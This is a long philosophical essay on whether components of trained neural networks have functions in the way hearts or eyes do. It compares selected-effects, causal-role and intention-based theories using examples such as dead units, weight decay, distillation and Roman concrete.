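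Critics can answer that the weak sense is too weak, since a man of below-average height departs from an average but has nothing wrong with him. The naturalist has to explain why the standard should be past contributions to reproduction, or to a lower loss, rather than one of the many other measures in the same history. Valerie Hardcastle doubts that selection can make the standard independent of our interests, because she thinks a theory that appeals to selection just reflects our interest in selection. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of the volume containing her essay replies that selection matters because it makes the trait spread. That seems right, but it justifies the standard by selection's role in explaining why the trait is there, so the justification is only as good as that explanation.

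A part's selection history can also imply a standard that nobody would apply to it. The cavefish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a rudimentary cyst where its ancestors had eyes. Selection once favoured the organ for seeing, but Garson points out that the cyst is a functionless leftover, not a defective eye. The usual remedy is to count only recent selection. Paul Griffiths defined "recent" more precisely as a period in which we would expect the trait to shrink if it contributed nothing to fitness, given the mutation rate and the population size.

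Training can supply a similar period. Engineers often use weight decay, which multiplies each weight at every step by 1 − *ηλ*, a number slightly below one, where *η* is the step size and *λ* is the decay strength. If the loss does not counteract the decay, a weight halves in about 0.69/(*ηλ*) steps, or roughly 7,000 steps when *ηλ* is 0.0001. If better heads made an early copying head redundant 50,000 steps before the end of training, only a shrunken remnant would be left, like the cyst, and we could say that the head has lost its function instead of calling it defective. Without weight decay, nothing makes unused weights shrink, and it is less clear how recent the history has to be.

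Another way to avoid the objection is to give up the idea that parts malfunction. Cummins does this, and so in effect does Christopher Boorse, who defines functions as contributions to an organism's goals. According to the review, Boorse holds that a heart that can't pump isn't a normal heart and so doesn't have the function of pumping. It follows that no heart can malfunction.

### Presence

Cummins had complained in 1975 that philosophers wrongly expected a part's function to explain why the part is there. In *Neo-teleology* (2002) he turned this complaint against selected-effects theories. His target is the view that animals have hearts because of what hearts are for, and that natural selection makes this so. He thinks that this view trivialises natural selection. His argument runs roughly as follows:

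1. If selection explains why animals have a trait by what the trait does, then animals with the trait once competed with animals that lacked it, and won because of what it does.
2. Hearts, eyes and wings never faced such a competition. The rivals all had the trait, and some had a version that worked better.
3. Therefore selection doesn't explain, by what hearts, eyes and wings do, why animals have them.

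Cummins argues that if sparrows had wings because wings enable flight, a winged bird would once have been born into a population of wingless songbirds, and its descendants would have taken over. In Birch's corresponding account of the heart, a mutation first allowed a tube to contract, in animals that had neither hearts nor blood to pump, and selection then favoured one small improvement after another. Beating hearts never competed with hearts that didn't beat. Selection worked on the differences between versions, and pumping was common to the later ones.

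One reply is to make a weaker claim about what selection explains. Birch notes that selecting red flowers over flowers of other colours can explain why the flowers are red, even if it can't explain why there are flowers. Selection can likewise explain why our hearts are efficient without explaining why we have hearts. Millikan thinks her theory doesn't need to be weakened in this way. According to the review, she answers that even when a genetic change only makes a trait work better, the animals with the change leave more offspring and some of the others don't survive.

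Birch replies that we don't need to find a moment when the trait itself competed. He pictures evolution as moving a population uphill on a landscape whose height is fitness, and compares it to a ball dropped onto an uneven surface. If the ball would have reached the same hollow from many starting points, the shape of the surface explains why it is there, even if we don't know its path. Similarly, wings are there to enable flight because cumulative selection tends to lead towards traits that are in some sense optimal, and flight makes wings optimal for a bird. This explanation works only if the fitness landscape is reasonably smooth and constant.

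People often picture gradient descent in almost the same way, as a ball rolling down a surface whose height is the loss. That picture alone doesn't show what an update does to a component, and whether gradient descent escapes Cummins's objection depends on that.

### Does selection explain why this sparrow has wings?

Elliott Sober raised a related problem about individuals. Selection may explain why efficient wings are common among sparrows, but he denies that it explains why any particular sparrow has them. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out the argument using Sober's family tree, in which each organism has a single parent. Organism 2 has trait B and leaves no offspring, while organism 3 has trait G and leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which inherit G.

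Selection for G explains why organism 3 had offspring and organism 2 had none. But if selection had favoured B instead, organism 3 would either have had no offspring or still have had offspring with G. Either way, organism 4 would not have had B. Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why organism 4 has G rather than B. He compares this to his sweet tooth, which explains why a waiter brings him dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

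Neander objected that this treats selection as only removing variants, never helping to create them. Many traits depend on several genes, and if selection has already made some of those genes common, the full combination is more likely to arise. So selection affects which traits arise as well as which spread. Denis Walsh defended Sober, arguing that his reasoning also covers these traits, because a change in selection alone would not have given a particular individual different genes.

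Birch grants most of Sober's premises but rejects the test behind them. According to that test, selection explains an individual's trait only if different selection would have given that individual a different trait. Suppose I can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Clearing the leaves alone wouldn't get me there, and neither would ending the strike alone. By Sober's test, neither explains why I am in London and not in Paris, although together they obviously do. In some cases the test even implies that the genes of a moth's parents don't help to explain its colour. McLoone (2022), in *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*, still counts the dispute among the ongoing debates in philosophy of biology.

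Sober's argument applies most directly to networks when engineers choose among whole models. If they train a thousand image classifiers, keep the best twenty, and find edge detectors in all of them, their choice may explain why edge detectors are so common among the models they kept. By Sober's reasoning, it doesn't explain why any one of those models has them, because that model would have had the same weights if the engineers had kept all thousand. Gradient descent changes the weights of a single model, so applying Sober's argument to it would require further argument.

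Capraru thinks a theory of function can avoid this dispute by appealing to the history of a particular heart or wing and leaving open what natural selection itself explains.

### The leaking hose and the dead unit

If a theory doesn't require selection, however, it may count effects as functions when they aren't. Garson retells Boorse's 1976 counterexample to Wright's formula. A laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical, which knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, and it knocks them out because it is there, so it meets both of Wright's conditions. But hardly anyone would say that knocking out scientists is the leak's function.

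Something similar can happen inside a network. Many networks contain units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU with two inputs multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

output = max(0, *z*)

Suppose that such a unit is in the first layer of an image classifier, and that its inputs are the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. Early in training, one very large update leaves it with *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 0.3 and *b* = −2. The highest that *z* can now be is 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 = −1.2, so the unit outputs zero for every image. The gradient for its first weight is

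∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = ∂*L*/∂(output) · *s* · *x*₁

where *s* is the slope of the output as *z* changes, which is 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when it is negative. For this unit *s* is always 0, so the gradient is always 0 too, and the same holds for *w*₂ and *b*. Plain gradient descent will never change any of the three. Engineers call a unit like this dead.

The dead unit fits Wright's formula. It keeps its weights because it outputs zero for every image, as later updates would probably have changed them otherwise, and it outputs zero because it has those weights. But outputting zero is not its purpose, because the unit contributes nothing to the classifier, which might do better with a working unit in its place. Even if the flat slope protects the weights and the zero output merely accompanies it, the unit then keeps its weights because it stays where the slope is flat, and staying there isn't its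 purpose either.

Selected-effects theorists can deny that the leak in the hose has a function because it didn't win out over alternatives by being better at knocking out scientists. Buller's weak theory doesn't require alternatives, but it gives functions only to traits that organisms inherit, so it also excludes the leak. Neither answer applies straightforwardly to networks, because it isn't obvious that a unit's weights compete with alternatives or inherit anything.

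For networks, we could instead require that an effect lowered the loss and that the weights took their present form because it did. The dead unit fails this condition, since its weights lasted only because the updates stopped reaching them.

A theory that bases a trained component's purpose only on what the component did during training avoids the objection about backward causation. Theories that base it on the designers' intentions still face the worry about hidden minds, because they have to connect an intention about the whole model to a part that nobody had in mind. Theories based on training still face the presence objection. They have to show that a component has its weights because of what earlier versions of it did, without giving dead units a purpose. If they can't, they also have no answer to the objection about norms, because we have no reason to judge a component by past effects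 that don't explain why it is there.

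## Does training give parts functions in the way natural selection does?

Selected-effects theorists devised their account for parts such as hearts and eyes, which offspring inherit from their parents. Weights in a network don't reproduce, but the account might still apply to them. Justin Garson and Nicholas Shea, both with learning brains in mind, have each proposed a version that doesn't require reproduction.

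In Garson's generalised selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the activity that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Retention is differential when some members of the population last longer than others because of what they do. For example, a young brain forms many more synapses (connections between neurons) than it keeps, and a synapse's activity affects whether it survives. Surviving synapses don't reproduce, but Garson thinks they have functions just as hearts do.

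If a theory like this doesn't require reproduction, it risks attributing functions to almost everything. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks a pebble's hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson excludes the pebbles with the words "within a population", by which he means a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Synapses compete for the same target cells, but a pebble's hardness doesn't affect how long its neighbours last.

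In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea holds that a feature has the function of producing an effect if that effect helped to stabilise the feature, meaning that the feature persisted because of it. This doesn't require a population, since learning from feedback can stabilise a feature, as natural selection can. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) explains that Shea lists the processes that confer functions instead of looking for one general condition that would exclude cases like the leaking hose. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about the same outcome in varied circumstances.

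Not all learning involves feedback. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, sets three conditions for selection: replication, variation, and an interaction with the environment that makes some variants replicate more than others. He thinks an animal meets them when it tries various actions and repeats the ones that bring a reward. But a lion cub can learn to hunt by watching older lions, before it has succeeded or failed at hunting. Justine Kingsbury adds that children learn grammar without anyone correcting most of their mistakes. Artiga accepts both examples and concludes that only some learning is selection. A language model comes closer to meeting the conditions than a child learning grammar does, because its training compares every prediction with the token that came next in the text.

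On Shea's account, training can confer functions fairly easily, but on Garson's it must also provide a population whose members compete.

### Variation

Natural selection works on variants that exist, whereas gradient descent works on a single network. The gradient describes how that network would perform with slightly different weights, but nobody builds those variants.

Engineers can also train a network with a real population. The computer makes many copies of the network, adds a small random change to the weights of each, measures how well each copy does, and moves the original towards the better copies. Let *ε* be a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each weight, and let *σ* be a small number that sets the size of the changes. Then, for a smooth loss,

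*L*(*w* + *σε*) ≈ *L*(*w*) + *σ* *ε* · ∇*L*(*w*)

Here ∇*L* is the list of all the gradients. If we multiply both sides by *ε*, divide by *σ* and average over many copies, the first term on the right vanishes and the second becomes ∇*L*(*w*). So with enough copies and small enough changes, this method moves the weights in almost exactly the direction that gradient descent would.

It would be strange if the heads of a network trained this way had functions while nearly identical heads, trained by gradient descent on the same task, had none. A strict selected-effects theorist could accept this, because on that theory, functions depend on history, and the two histories differ. But even the population method doesn't retain the successful variants, since the computer discards every copy after each step and keeps only the adjusted original.

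A more important difference is that gradient descent aims its changes. Suppose a weight starts at exactly zero, as engineers sometimes arrange. It multiplies an input *x* and adds the result to a prediction that is too low by *e*. If the loss is *e*²/2, then

∂*L*/∂*w* = −*ex*

Suppose a weight has had no effect on anything so far, but its gradient isn't zero. The first update will give it a value that reduces the error. Natural selection can't work this way, because a trait has to arise and have its effect before selection can favour it. The weight's first change therefore can't be explained by anything the weight did. Later, once the weight is contributing to the prediction, that contribution can help explain why it keeps its value.

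### Competition

Components can compete to reduce the same error. Once one head predicts repeated phrases well, little error remains on those phrases, so a second head that could do the same job gets almost no gradient from them.

A small model shows how far this can go. A network has two pathways, and the correct output is always 1. Each pathway consists of two weights in a row, *u* and *v*, so its strength is *s* = *uv*. The pathways also receive inputs of different sizes, *k*₁ and *k*₂. The output is *k*₁*s*₁ + *k*₂*s*₂, the error *e* is 1 minus the output, and the loss is *e*²/2. Engineers apply weight decay of strength *λ*. If the two weights in each pathway start out equal and positive, gradient descent in very small steps gives

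d*s*₁/d*t* = 2*s*₁(*k*₁*e* − *λ*)

d*s*₂/d*t* = 2*s*₂(*k*₂*e* − *λ*)

Each pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, as a population of animals does, and the error acts as a shared food supply. Let *k*₁ = 1, *k*₂ = 0.8 and *λ* = 0.01, and let both strengths start at 0.01. At first both pathways grow. The second stops growing at a strength of about 0.3, when the error *e* has fallen to 0.0125 and *k*₂*e* equals *λ*. The first keeps growing and reduces the error further, which makes the second shrink towards nothing. The first ends with a strength of 0.99.

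This looks like differential retention within a population of two. The first pathway outlasted the second because it did more to reduce the error, leaving too little error to sustain the second against weight decay. Without weight decay, both pathways would have stopped growing when the error ran out, and both would have survived. Whether components compete in Garson's sense therefore depends on how engineers set up the training, and experiments are needed to determine whether circuits in real networks do.

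Some people look for a larger population in the network's random starting weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and Carbin trained image classifiers, removed the weights that ended up smallest, reset the rest to their original random values and trained again. In several small networks, a fifth of the weights or fewer were enough to match the accuracy of the whole network. The reduced networks learned more slowly and did worse when given new random starting values, so the success of these subnetworks, which Frankle and Carbin call winning tickets, depended partly on their original starting values. They also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training finds and trains such a subnetwork.

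Even if the conjecture is true, lottery tickets provide variation but don't show that there is competition. A network with *n* weights contains 2ⁿ subnetworks, and each weight belongs to half of them. A winning ticket and a losing one can share nearly all their weights, so one can't be kept or eliminated independently of the other. The losing tickets also stay in the network until a researcher removes weights. That removal is differential retention, but the researcher keeps the largest weights regardless of what they do.

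### Who thinks training confers functions?

Several philosophers hold that training confers functions, usually as a step towards a theory of meaning. According to teleosemantics, what an internal state represents depends on its function. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and selection favoured it because it helped them catch more flies. In Neander's view, this is why the state represents small, dark, moving things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) draw the analogy with language models, where the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss during training.

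In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) develop this idea in more detail, asking whether a model trained only on text can have internal states about things outside text, such as dogs or uranium. For a state to be about a thing, they require that it carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of human testimony, and that a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

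Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the second condition concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose human judges prefer the more accurate of two answers, and fine-tuning makes such answers more likely. They argue that internal states that help the model answer accurately then persist because of the information they carry about the world. An inaccurate answer therefore fails by a standard that concerns the world and not just the text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since the models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is and whether its states have meaning are separate questions. That seems right, because a toad's visual state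 can have a function even though the toad's abilities are limited.

They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed directions in activation space that encode whether each square is empty or belongs to the player to move or the opponent. When researchers altered one of these directions, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. The experiment is good evidence that the directions contribute to the predictions. The further claim that the directions exist because they contributed rests on what we know about training in general.

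Fintan Mallory has applied the same kind of theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which networks represent words. Butlin makes the broadest claim. He argues that training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others, so a stabilised feature has the function of doing whatever caused training to stabilise it. For example, certain patterns of activity in the image classifier AlexNet usually occurred when the picture was of a panda, so training preserved the weights that turn these patterns into the answer "panda".

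AlexNet learned from examples labeled with correct answers, which is called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each action, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. A system that learns to play a video game this way may learn to make a move that earns no points now but leads to a position where it can earn many. Butlin thinks both kinds of training give functions to features, but only reinforcement learning gives the whole system goals. On his view, saying that an induction head is for copying doesn't commit us to saying that the model has goals.

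If training confers functions this easily, very simple devices will have them too. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also adjust the settings of an ordinary automatic controller, the kind that might hold an oven at a steady temperature, until it behaves successfully. A defender of the view can accept that these settings have functions, since it doesn't follow that the controller understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models understand anything either.

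### Learning the wrong thing

Carolyn Price raises a different objection, which Artiga illustrates with two mice. Frederick eats a poisonous leaf, falls ill and learns to avoid the plant. Natasha eats blackberries on a day when acid rain has contaminated them, falls ill and learns to avoid blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Natasha has learned the wrong thing, but by exactly the same process as Frederick, so if the process sets the standard, nothing has gone wrong.

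Networks can make the same mistake as Natasha. In the classifier that labels cows by detecting grass, a unit may have come to detect grass because doing so lowered the loss. Its training history then gives it the function of detecting grass, so it is working as it should when it responds to an empty meadow. Most engineers would say the network has learned the wrong thing, but they can't derive that judgement from the unit's training history.

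Price concludes that the standard comes from natural selection, which shaped the mouse's ability to learn. Artiga thinks both standards can apply, because learning can give an animal new functions and also develops functions that the learning mechanism already had. A mouse's ability to learn aversions is for avoiding poison, and it failed in Natasha's case. The counterpart in a network would be the training procedure. Butlin notes that forms of learning get their functions from either natural selection or design. Training procedures are designed, so anyone who calls the grass detector a mistake has to appeal to what the engineers wanted.

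Artiga also uses a distinction of Millikan's to explain how a function can cover new cases. The function of a chameleon's skin is to follow a rule, which is to match the colour of whatever the chameleon is sitting on, even if no chameleon has ever sat on anything of that colour before. Similarly, an induction head can have the function of continuing repeated patterns, including patterns made of tokens that never occurred together in training.

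### How much credit does each component earn?

If training confers functions through effects on the loss, we might hope to measure how much each component contributed to lowering it. Imagine gradient descent in infinitely small steps, so that the weights change smoothly at the rate d*w*/d*t* = −∇*L*. The rate at which the loss changes is the gradient multiplied by the rate at which the weights change:

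d*L*/d*t* = ∇*L* · d*w*/d*t* = −‖∇*L*‖²

Here ‖∇*L*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the gradients. If we divide the weights into components, with each weight in exactly one of them, the sum divides in the same way:

d*L*/d*t* = −Σ ‖∇_c *L*‖²

where ∇_c *L* contains only the gradients for the weights in component *c*. A component's credit is its share of the total fall in the loss, and since squares are never negative, no component can ever earn negative credit. It earns nothing only while all its gradients are zero.

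This gives the right answer for the edge-detecting unit whose random weights the engineers froze, because that unit never changed and so received no credit. But almost everything else in the network receives some credit, so if any amount is enough for a function, nearly every component has one. This is true however the network is divided into components. A "component" made up of every hundredth weight would receive credit just as an attention head does.

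A component can also receive credit in this calculation and end up doing nothing. In the two-pathway model, training lowers the loss plus the weight-decay penalty, so we can apply the calculation to that sum. The second pathway ended with no strength, but it received credit both while it grew and while it shrank, because each change lowered the sum at the time.

Real training takes finite steps on small batches of data, so a step can raise the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues measured this in *LCA: Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training* (2019). They followed small image classifiers through training. At each step, they multiplied the change in each weight by its gradient over the whole training set, allowing for how the gradient changed during the step. These products, added up over all weights and steps, give the total change in the loss. Each weight therefore has a share of that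 change, which can lower the loss or raise it.

On any given training step, the changes to barely more than half of the weights lowered the loss. Over all of training, the changes to some entire layers raised the loss more than they lowered it. Lan and colleagues suspect that these layers always lagged slightly behind the others, so they kept receiving corrections that were no longer needed.

So in real training, unlike the idealised kind, a record of credit does distinguish between components, but it still isn't a record of their functions. Negative credit means that the changes to a layer did more harm than good, but the layer may still do something essential. In one of the networks, the last layer had negative credit, although it produces the answer and the network could not classify anything without it. The method also gives credit to weights rather than to their effects, so we can't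 use it to find out whether a head got its credit for copying or for translating.

### What keeps a component there?

Credit has these problems because it rewards change, whatever the change leads to. Griffiths's remedy for the eyes of cavefish was to ask whether a trait would shrink if it stopped being useful, and with weight decay we can ask the same about a component. Engineers often apply the decay by adding a penalty to the loss, so that training lowers

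*L*(*w*) + (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖²

Suppose that training continues until the weights settle at a stationary point, where the gradient of this total is zero. Then for each component *c*, with weights *w*_c,

∇_c *L* = −*λw*_c

The effect on the loss pushes the weights away from zero exactly as hard as the decay pulls them towards it. If we now shrink the component by a small fraction *ε*, the loss changes by approximately

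−*ε* *w*_c · ∇_c *L* = *ελ*‖*w*_c‖²

which is positive unless the component's weights are all zero. So at a stationary point, shrinking any surviving component a little makes the network worse at its task. If the component had stopped affecting the loss, its weights would have decayed.

This account now handles the dead unit correctly. The unit's gradient is always zero, so nothing opposes the decay and its weights shrink towards zero. Decay doesn't affect the frozen edge detector, so its weights stay the same whether or not it is useful, and it has no function on this account.

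This is the closest that gradient descent comes to retaining a component because of its effects, but it doesn't show which effects keep the component there or how important the component is. How much a small reduction raises the loss depends only on the size of the weights. If *λ* is 0.0005 and the squares of a component's weights add up to 40, then shrinking it by one per cent raises the loss by about 0.0002, whether it copies phrases or closes brackets. Removing it entirely might raise the loss by far more, or in principle even lower it. As with credit, a group made up of every hundredth weight in the network would also pass the test.

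We can narrow down the job a little. The training loss is an average over many examples, so the force that opposes the decay is too. A researcher could therefore work out how much of that force comes from repeated English text and how much from translations. If nearly all of it came from repeated text, that would be a reason to say that copying keeps the head there. But the head may do several things on the same text, and this method wouldn't separate them.

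The argument fails for some weights. Many networks rescale the output of a group of weights to a standard size, so doubling all the weights in the group leaves the rescaled output the same. Shrinking the group then has no effect on the loss, which means that *w*_c · ∇_c *L* = 0. But the stationary-point equation makes this quantity equal to −*λ*‖*w*_c‖², which is zero only if all the weights are zero, so a surviving group can never be at a stationary point. In practice such weights don't vanish. Each update from the loss is at right angles to the group's weight vector, so it makes the vector slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than the other sides, and this can balance the decay. Even a group whose updates were pure noise could keep its size.

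Other decay rules change the result too. Engineers often train language models with AdamW, a method that rescales each weight's gradient according to how large its recent gradients have been and applies the decay separately. Once the weights settle, shrinking one still tends to raise the loss, but the amount depends on the rescaling as well as on the weight's size. If engineers made the weights decay towards their random starting values instead of zero, a useless weight would stay at its starting value indefinitely. Engineers also often stop training before the weights have settled, and then the equation holds at best approximately.

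### Does training escape the presence objection?

Sober's doubt about whether selection can explain an individual's traits doesn't apply to gradient descent, because gradient descent changes the weights of the same attention head throughout training. If the loss had rewarded something else, that head would have had different weights.

Whether training escapes Cummins's objection is less clear. He argued that selection explains why we have better hearts, but not why we have hearts at all. An attention head that copies well developed from one that happened to copy slightly, so perhaps training explains only why it copies better. In the two-pathway model, a pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, so one whose weights both started at exactly zero would never have grown. Training took the first pathway from 0.01 to 0.99, but it didn't produce the initial 0.01.

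Training can give a job to a weight that starts at zero, even though no earlier version of the weight did that job less well. But a selected-effects theorist has to explain the weight's first change by something the weight had already done. It hadn't done anything yet, so the explanation appeals instead to what it would do if changed.

Weight decay provides a better answer. If the first pathway had stopped reducing the error when its strength was 0.01, decay would have halved that strength about every 35 units of time until almost nothing was left. So the pathway's effect on the error explains why it exists as well as why it is strong. Cummins said hearts never competed with the absence of hearts, but under weight decay a component is always in something like that competition, because its weights shrink toward zero unless their effects maintain them.

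This reply works only where the maintenance argument holds. For a network trained without weight decay, or for weights whose scale doesn't matter, a defender can make only the weaker claim that training explains how well a component does its job. That may be enough for most purposes. When a network's random tendency to copy before training is too slight to detect in its predictions, insisting that training only improved it is a little pedantic.

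### Networks made by chance

On any of these historical views, two identical components can differ in function. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a case they call Swamp LLM. The name comes from a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a perfect copy of a man. In their version, an engineer sets a network's weights at random, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a trained language model. The two networks give the same answers, and every ablation has the same result in both. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the internal states of the accidental network have no functions and aren't about anything. Butlin takes the same view of agency, and doesn't count the man from the swamp as an agent when he first appears.

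On this view, if an engineer damages the same head in both networks, only the trained network has a malfunctioning part, although both now make the same mistakes. Many people will find that hard to believe. Defenders can reply that the accident is too unlikely to matter. If a model has a billion weights, each equally likely to take any of 65,536 values, it would match the trained network by chance about once in 2^16,000,000,000 attempts, a number with nearly five billion digits. Anyone who finds such weights can therefore be sure that training produced them. But chance can easily produce a single useful unit, such as the frozen edge detector, so no one can tell from a small component's weights alone whether training produced it.

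The accidental network could soon acquire functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief further training would begin to establish them. If the maintenance argument is right, this could happen without any change in the weights. Suppose engineers begin to train the network with weight decay, and the accidental weights are already at a point where the decay and the loss gradient cancel exactly. After many thousands of steps the weights are the same as before, but they are now there because of what they do, since they would otherwise have decayed. This is an odd consequence, but a historical theory should probably accept it, because a heart that selection has only kept from deteriorating for a million years also has a function.

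Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a network that was trained on text prediction but not fine-tuned, and that happens to have the same weights as a fine-tuned model. On their view, it has whatever functions text prediction can confer and none of those that fine-tuning would have added. So we can't tell from the weights alone whether a state has the function of tracking the truth.

### Copies and distilled models

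Copying a trained model is much more common. When a company copies the file of weights to a thousand computers, nobody trains the copies, but they have their weights because the original had them. This fits Millikan's account well. The copied heads belong to the same family as the original head, which was copied because of what training had made it do, so they inherit its function. Butlin holds that a system is still an agent after engineers stop training it if the right kind of learning produced its outputs, and the same reasoning applies to functions. A copy of the accidental network inherits no functions, because the original had none.

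Distillation is a less direct way of reproducing a model. Engineers train a smaller network, the student, to give the same probabilities as a larger one, the teacher. The student's weights come from its own training, so its components get their functions from that training rather than inheriting them from the teacher. They may not correspond to the teacher's components, since two networks can do the same task differently, as the clock and pizza networks do.

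The student's training also sets a different standard. Suppose the teacher's induction head causes the "Mrs Potter" error and so raises the teacher's loss on that token. A head in the student that reproduces the error lowers the student's loss, because that loss measures only how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. If the two heads get their functions from their effects on the loss, the same prediction counts against the teacher's head and in favour of the student's.

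Butlin discusses a similar case, in which engineers use supervised learning to imitate a system that learned from rewards. The imitation makes the same moves in the same situations, and some of those moves are good because of what they lead to later. But its training rewarded it only for matching examples of the original's moves. Those moves are in the examples because of what they lead to, so their results explain the imitation's behaviour only indirectly. Butlin concludes that the imitation isn't an agent and has no goals, even if it matches the original exactly, though its parts can still have functions.

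## Can the purposes of designers and users give functions to parts nobody designed?

On the historical accounts, a component gets its function from training, and what people later do with the model makes no difference. We don't usually think about tools this way. A kettle is for boiling water because somebody designed it to do that and people use it to do that. A trained network is an artefact too, so perhaps its parts get their functions from what people want the network to do.

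An account like this would avoid much of the trouble with purposes. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, explains that philosophers usually base an artefact's function on human intentions because they don't want to say that a television has ends of its own. If the ends belong to the people who watch it, the television's purpose is no more puzzling than those people's own purposes. The manufacturer's intentions also come before the product and provide a standard for it.

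The difficulty is that the manufacturer of a language model had the model in mind, not the induction head.

### What someone has to believe

It isn't obvious how intentions give a thing its function, even in ordinary cases. On Peter McLaughlin's theory, an agent's beliefs and desires confer the function, even if the beliefs are false or the desires irrational. Kroes calls this theory permissive, but his examples show how hard it is to say what else to require. If I try to staple papers with my telephone, I fail, and the telephone doesn't become a stapler. This suggests that a function requires success, but a television that doesn't work because its switch is broken is still a television. Success also isn't enough to make something a tool of a certain kind. A coin that turns a screw doesn't become a screwdriver, though Kroes allows that it is momentarily for driving screws.

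Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, ask for justified beliefs. Their ICE theory combines intentions, causal contribution and the history of design and use. It makes a function relative to a use plan, which is the series of steps that a user takes with an object to reach a goal. For a kettle, the plan is to fill it, switch it on and wait. An engineer may say that the kettle's element has the function of heating water if:

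- she believes that the element can heat water when someone follows the plan, and that this is part of the reason why the plan works;
- she can justify these beliefs, for instance from physics or from tests;
- the people who devised the plan chose the element because it can heat water.

An induction head doesn't meet these conditions when training ends. At that point nobody has any beliefs about what this head can do, and nobody chose it for doing it. Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. His reason, as Iwan Williams reports it in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. If we take these to be the beliefs that the ICE theory requires, the argument is:

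1. A component has an intention-derived function only if somebody justifiably believes that it can do something and that its doing so helps the system do its job.
2. Engineers have no such beliefs about the components of an opaque network.
3. Therefore these components have no intention-derived functions.

In ordinary design, as Kroes describes it, engineers often begin with a black box. They specify what should go in and what should come out, then look for a physical structure that meets the specification. They can repeat this for each part inside the box. The engineers of a neural network write such a specification only for the whole model.

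But Premise 2 is too strong for some components. In *Learning by Design* (2021), Enni and Assent argue that engineers design trained models, "albeit indirectly", and set out eight kinds of choice that engineers make, including the training data, the architecture and the way of comparing rival models. Their running example is an invented project based on AlexNet, in which the engineers choose five convolutional layers (layers that detect patterns among neighbouring pixels) because they expect the layers to build up complex patterns from simpler ones. These engineers have a belief about what a large part of the network will do, but it may be false. Enni and Assent mention experiments showing that networks of this kind, which people had assumed were detecting increasingly complex shapes, were biased towards texture. Even a true belief about a layer isn't a belief about any particular unit in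 it.

Researchers can also acquire the missing beliefs later, as Olsson and colleagues did about induction heads. It would be odd if their paper had given the heads a function that the heads didn't have the week before. Kroes, following Sven Ove Hansson, distinguishes assigning a function from ascribing one. People who start using a cushion as a shoulder rest for a violin assign it that function. An archaeologist who says what an ancient tool was for ascribes a function, and is right or wrong depending on what its makers and users intended. An interpretability researcher is like the archaeologist, except that no maker or user had any intentions about the head. If Hurshman is right, the head has no function of this kind for the researcher to discover.

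### Roman concrete

Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, rejects premise 1 in a reply he presented at ESPP 2026, the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. On his account, a system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its engineers trained it only to predict the next token. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to what the system is for by doing F, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

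Williams's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals helped it do so. Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming those structures.

The example resembles a trained network quite closely. Jackson and colleagues (2017), whom Williams cites, describe these minerals as products of reactions between water and rock. The Romans chose the ingredients of the concrete, but the plates formed without the Romans putting them there, just as induction heads form in a model without engineers putting them there.

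However, the example doesn't cleanly separate Williams's account from the historical ones. Builders may have kept to the recipe because earlier walls had lasted. If so, the minerals were in later walls partly because of what they had done in earlier ones, and a selected-effects theorist could also say that they had a function. The accounts differ more clearly over the first wall that anyone built this way. On Williams's account, its minerals already had their function, just as the dropped screw did on Kitcher's, but on a selected-effects account they did not.

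### What the functions are supposed to do

Williams wants these functions for a theory of what a model's internal states represent, and he sets three tests for them. Two are that components should be able to malfunction, which Cummins's causal-role functions don't allow, and that states should be able to misrepresent. Suppose a component of the factual chatbot has the function of carrying information about whether a city is a capital, and it indicates that Sydney is one. It has failed to contribute to what the chatbot is for, so on Williams's account it misrepresents Sydney.

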